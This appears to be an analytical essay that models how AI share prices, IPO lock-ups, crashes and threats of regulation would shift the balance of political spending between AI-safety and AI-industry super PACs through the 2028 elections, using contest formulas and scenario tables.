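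The 90% exposure is the most doubtful input. It may be right for Anthropic's staff, but unnamed donors gave about 70% of the $80 million, and some of them may own few AI shares. On the industry side, the Brockmans' fortune is mostly in OpenAI. If people like them replaced Andreessen Horowitz as Leading the Future's main donors, while Anthropic's staff sold shares and bought other assets, the industry side's funds could be more exposed to AI share prices than the safety side's by 2028.

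The model also assumes that a crash doesn't affect other assets. If the donors' other assets fell by 30% at the same time, the ratio would rise by a factor of 1.47 instead of 1.76, because industry donors would lose more on their holdings outside AI.

Transformer found that many Anthropic employees already give candidates the $7,000 maximum, so contribution limits further weaken the effect of wealth. A well-paid engineer can also still afford $7,000 after a crash. About 22% of the staff's recorded giving goes to candidates or to AnthroPAC. If that amount stays fixed and the rest follows their wealth, a boom multiplies staff giving by 2.4 instead of 2.8, and a crash reduces it to 51% instead of 37%.

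### What an extra dollar does when both funds grow

The resource ratio compares the two funds but doesn't measure how much difference one more gift makes. Economists often use a simple contest formula for this, in which each side's influence equals its share of the total spending. With S for safety money and I for industry money,

safety share = S ÷ (S + I)

With S = 80 and I = 140, the safety share is 80 ÷ 220, or 36.4%. If both funds grow fivefold, the share is 400 ÷ 1,100, which is still 36.4% because the multiplier k cancels out.

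The effect of an extra safety dollar does not stay the same. It is the slope of the formula:

effect of one more dollar = I ÷ (S + I)²

If both funds grow by a factor of k, the effect of an extra dollar on the safety share falls to 1/k of its earlier size. At the starting sums, an extra $1 million raises the share by 0.29 percentage points. After both funds grow fivefold, it raises the share by 0.06 points.

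This matters most to a donor who holds no AI shares, such as a retired lawyer with $10 million to give. If both sides' funds grow fivefold, the lawyer would need $50 million to have the same effect as before. A donor who used to give $10 million, and whose wealth rose fivefold with AI shares, could give $50 million without giving a larger fraction of that wealth. This is a political version of the case for mission hedging.

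The next table applies the formula to the three scenarios, in which the two sides' funds grow at different rates.

| Scenario | Safety share | Safety share after an extra $10m | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36.4% | 39.1% | 2.8 |
| Fast progress | 44.4% | 45.5% | 1.1 |
| Slow progress | 38.0% | 40.4% | 2.4 |
| Crash | 24.5% | 30.3% | 5.8 |

The lawyer's $10 million has about five times as much effect after a crash as in a boom. Donors outside AI are therefore most useful to the safety side as insurance against a crash, because they will still have money when its other donors have lost theirs.

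They might also give before a boom, but that helps only if the super PAC spends the money early, for example on a state campaign in 2027, or if a large bank balance scares off opponents. If the super PAC holds the gift in cash until 2028, the money will be as small beside the other side's fund as a gift made that year.

Each side's share of AI spending doesn't measure its chance of winning. Fortune (2026) reported that safety super PACs spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores in New York, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. The safety side had 70% of the AI money, but Bores lost. The formula leaves out everything else in the race, including how well known each candidate was at the start and how much money the winner, Micah Lasher, had from other sources. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps that he would not take his cues from either.

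### Decisions before the lock-up ends

A rise in Anthropic's share price adds little to political budgets while the shareholders can't sell. Most staff must wait until the spring of 2027, and the founders must hold some of their shares until November. The new Congress meets in January, and most state legislatures do much of their work in the first half of the year. According to The Nation (2026), Leading the Future wants a national framework that would override AI laws passed by 38 states in 2025. A serious attempt to pass that framework could therefore come before the safety side's new wealth is available.

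Donors can't spend the value of their AI shares until they can sell them. If neither side could sell, industry donors could use only half their starting wealth and safety donors only a tenth, the same as if the shares were worthless. The ratio of industry donors' usable wealth to safety donors' would then stay at five times the starting ratio of their total wealth, however high the share price rose.

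In practice the safety side would have more money than this. Anthropic's staff had already sold about $5 billion of shares in the 2026 tender offer, and 2% of that would be $100 million. Anthropic's restricted gifts could probably also pay for advertising about a bill, as long as the advertising was not meant to influence an election. The delay should matter much less for 2028, since both lock-ups will have ended before the first primaries.

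### One company falls while the others rise

The model gives every AI company the same k, but most of the safety side's known AI wealth is in Anthropic. In the next table, Anthropic's shares can change in value separately from other AI shares. The table assumes that safety donors own only Anthropic among AI companies and that industry donors own only the others.

| | Other AI shares triple | Other AI shares fall by 70% |
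|---|---|---|
| Anthropic triples | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Anthropic stays flat | 2.00 | 0.65 |
| Anthropic falls by 70% | 5.41 | 1.76 |

The worst case for the safety side is a boom that leaves out Anthropic, which raises the ratio more than fivefold and is worse than a general crash. If other AI shares triple, Anthropic's must rise by a factor of at least 2.1 for safety donors to keep up.

Politics could cause such a split. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its IPO filing that its views on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list many unlikely risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this one had some basis. Curi reported that allies of President Trump had already begun a campaign against Anthropic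 and safety advocates connected to effective altruism.

Safety donors' political spending could therefore reduce the wealth that funds it. If the spending angers the administration and the administration acts against Anthropic, their main asset loses value. Industry donors who own many companies have less to fear from a dispute over one of them.

### Fast progress without profit

Valuations can also fall while AI keeps improving. If an AI company sells ten times as much computing work at a twentieth of the price, its revenue halves. A price war between labs could cause this. So could open-weight models, because a lab can't charge much for a model if customers can download one nearly as good and run it for the cost of the electricity and chips.

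The gains then go to the businesses that use AI. If the labs' shares fall by 70% but cheap AI raises the value of everything else the donors own by 50%, industry donors end up with 90% of their starting wealth and safety donors with 42%. The ratio therefore rises by a factor of 2.1, more than in an ordinary crash. Meta would do particularly well, because it could use cheaper AI in its advertising business and still pay for political committees.

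Governments can also weaken the link between a model's capability and its owner's earnings. The United States placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to a video accompanying Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). While such controls last, a company can't sell its best models to some foreign customers. A government that took fuller control of a lab might also limit the lab's profits. Election spending might then matter less too, because officials would make decisions that the company used to make.

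Safety donors do especially badly if AI advances but AI companies don't make a profit. AI may become more dangerous while the donors' shares lose value, so mission hedging fails when they need it.

### Industry money that follows regulation

The AI industry's wealth has been a poor predictor of its political giving. The Campaign Legal Center argues that companies spend most on politics when lawmakers are about to make major decisions, as older industries such as oil and pharmaceuticals have done for decades. Quartz likewise observed that super PACs tied to AI firms began to appear as lawmakers became interested in regulating AI.

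The model can include the threat of regulation as a multiplier on the share of wealth that industry donors give to politics. If an AI accident causes the crash and frightens these donors into doubling that share, their political money rises to 1.3 times its starting level, even though they have lost a third of their wealth. Safety money falls to 0.37 of its starting level, so the ratio rises to 3.5 times its starting value instead of 1.76 times. In a boom after Congress has passed the law the industry wants, industry donors might halve the share they give. Their political money would then stay the same while safety money nearly tripled, and the ratio would fall to 0.36 of its starting value.

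The midterms probably increased the threat to the industry, but by less than it might seem. Democrats won control of Congress amid widespread opposition to data centres (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but President Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. Leading the Future pointed out in a statement to Curi that AI regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate, which means support from both parties. That makes it hard to pass either strict federal rules or a law that overrides state AI laws. If Congress does neither, state legislatures will probably keep passing AI laws, and the industry will still have a reason to spend money on politics.

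The 2028 presidential election matters more, because the next president could sign a bill that Trump would veto. Industry donors who worry about such a bill have to give before the election, whatever AI shares are worth at the time.

Safety donors also react to their opponents. If they add 50 cents for every extra industry dollar, another $100 million for Leading the Future would bring in another $50 million for safety. The industry total would rise from $140 million to $240 million and the safety total from $80 million to $130 million, so the ratio would hardly change, even if AI valuations stayed flat.

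### Company cash after a crash

Crypto's political money survived the 2022 crash because companies with cash replaced Sam Bankman-Fried, the donor who had failed. Briefly's *AI Money Is Coming to a Midterm Near You* gives $70 million for his political operation in 2022 and $245 million for Fairshake in 2024. These figures must include more than direct election spending, which was much lower in both years, but by either measure the industry's political money more than tripled. Fairshake raised much of its money in 2023, before bitcoin regained its earlier peak.

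AI companies and investors could do the same. Investors in a venture capital fund usually commit to paying fees for about ten years, so a crash would not immediately reduce Andreessen Horowitz's income from the funds it already manages, but it would make new funds harder to raise. Meta's advertising revenue should also continue, although a recession would reduce it.

If Andreessen Horowitz gives the same $50 million after a crash and other industry money falls in proportion to wealth, the industry side has about $109 million, compared with $91 million in the basic model. If Anthropic also repeats its first $20 million gift and other safety donors lose wealth as before, the safety side has $42 million instead of $30 million. The ratio of industry to safety money is then 2.6, which is better for the safety side than the basic model's 3.1.

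But Anthropic does not let Public First Action spend the company's $20 million on elections. Without that money, the safety side has $22 million for campaigns, and the ratio rises from 2.3 before the crash to 4.9 after it. Company cash would therefore protect the safety side's public education work and the industry side's election campaigns.

### When safety donors need the money most

The forum post *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* (EA stands for effective altruism) argues more broadly against relying on AI shares. It argues that donations are probably most needed if AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, goes badly, which is also when AI shares would probably collapse. Donors who own shares in chipmakers, labs and companies that use AI would then have the most money when AI goes smoothly and the least when they urgently need it.

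The post also gives the main objection, that a large fall in AI shares would usually mean AI had turned out less powerful than investors expected. There would then be less danger and less need for safety money. The author responds by pointing to the technical evidence about AI's abilities.

The objection is about how often shares fall when AI goes badly, while the reply is about how often AI has been slow when shares fall. These are different probabilities, so both can be right. The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate this. AI shares either crash to 0.3 times their value or follow the earlier scenarios, rising to 3 times their value under fast progress and 1.2 times under slow progress.

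| What happens to AI | Chance | Chance of a crash in AI shares | Average change in safety wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 30% | 70% | ×0.61 |
| Fast progress that goes well | 50% | 10% | ×2.56 |
| Fast progress that goes badly | 20% | 40% | ×1.83 |

Shares crash in 34% of cases, and slow progress causes 62% of those crashes, so the reply is correct. The objection is also correct, because shares are four times as likely to crash when fast progress goes badly as when it goes well.

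For a donor choosing what to own, the chance that shares crash when AI goes badly matters most. In that bad case, safety donors have 2.8 times their starting wealth if shares hold up and 0.37 times if they crash. With a 40% chance of a crash, they have more on average than they have today, and they would have less only if the chance exceeded 74%. Even with a 40% chance, though, they run a serious risk of losing 63% of their wealth.

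A disaster could lead governments to ban a product, courts to hold a lab liable, or customers to leave. But dangerous AI is probably also very capable, and capable AI may earn large profits until shortly before anything goes wrong. The technical evidence the post relies on therefore supports only part of its argument. If AI is clearly powerful, a crash is less likely to mean that AI has disappointed, but it is also less likely to happen.

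How much safety donors can spend on elections could depend on when they sell their AI shares. If shares rise for two years and then collapse after an accident, donors will have money when the public most wants new rules only if they sold some on the way up instead of waiting for a higher price. This is mainly a reason to sell gradually and keep some of the proceeds outside AI, not a reason to avoid AI shares altogether.

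### Forecasts for 2028

No one appears to have published a dollar forecast of AI political money for 2028. Commentators in 2026 mostly predicted that the safety side would grow. Curi expected its supporters to gain political influence because of their donations and AI researchers' warnings.

Republicans made the strongest predictions. In the week of Anthropic's listing, one source told the New York Post that the company's newly rich employees were like "200 George Soroses", referring to the billionaire who funds liberal causes. Schultz and Christenson (2026), in *Republicans fret Anthropic IPO will enrich ‘evil’ far-left donors*, also quoted a Trump administration official alarmed by the listing. These fears come from political opponents and are useful for raising money. They could still lead Republican donors to give more in 2028 to match money that the safety side has not yet spent.

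The Post columnist Lydia Moynihan (2026) predicted in *Anthropic's historic IPO will flood billions to Dems* that billions would go to Democrats, largely because the founders pledged to give away 80% of their shares. But charities can't pass that money to campaigns. The column also cites a Bull Moose Project analysis that found 99.8% of political donations from Anthropic's board, founders and employees went to Democrats. That figure can't be right if the analysis was meant to include Tom Brown's $250,000 gift to a Republican super PAC. For that gift to be only 0.2% of the total, Anthropic's people would have had to give $125 million, more than 20 times their recorded donations to AI-related campaigns and committees.

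The industry's side of the ratio depends on whether donors will give again after a poor result. Crypto's donors face the same choice, and the managers of their fund, Fairshake, have given them a flattering account of its results. A spokesman said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million supported losing candidates. By White's count, the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, considerably more than earlier tallies.

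White argued that these super PACs get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the defeats have weakened that fear. If donors agree, they will expect less from each dollar and may give less. But Fairshake also advertised a success rate of 91% after 2024, and its donors kept giving. Leading the Future has a harder case to make to its donors, because it has no earlier victory as large as Fairshake's in Ohio in 2024.

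Other companies' spending suggests that the 2028 elections will be expensive. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* reports that corporations had spent $517 million on the 2026 midterms by September, compared with $461 million in the whole 2024 cycle. Presidential elections usually attract more money than midterms. AI groups would then have to spend more to get the same attention, even if the ratio between the two sides' funds stayed the same.

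The next table shows how a few donor decisions would affect the two sides' super PACs, and is not a forecast. It starts with the $76 million that Leading the Future's super PACs received in the 2026 cycle, the roughly $20 million that, according to Stan, they had left, and the $23 million that Public First's super PACs had received by June. In the scenario where Anthropic's staff give more, they sell $50 billion of shares and give about 0.1% of the proceeds to super PACs.

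| What donors do in the 2028 cycle | Industry side | Safety side | Resource ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides repeat their 2026 gifts | $96m | $23m | 4.2 |
| Both repeat, and Anthropic's staff give more | $96m | $73m | 1.3 |
| Industry donors stop, safety donors repeat | $20m | $23m | 0.9 |
| Industry donors stop, and Anthropic's staff give more | $20m | $73m | 0.3 |

The highest ratio in this table is about 15 times the lowest, but in the basic model the ratio after a crash is only about 2.5 times the ratio in a boom. The table leaves out the nonprofits, Meta's state committees and any large new donor, and a single decision by Elon Musk or Dustin Moskovitz could change every row.
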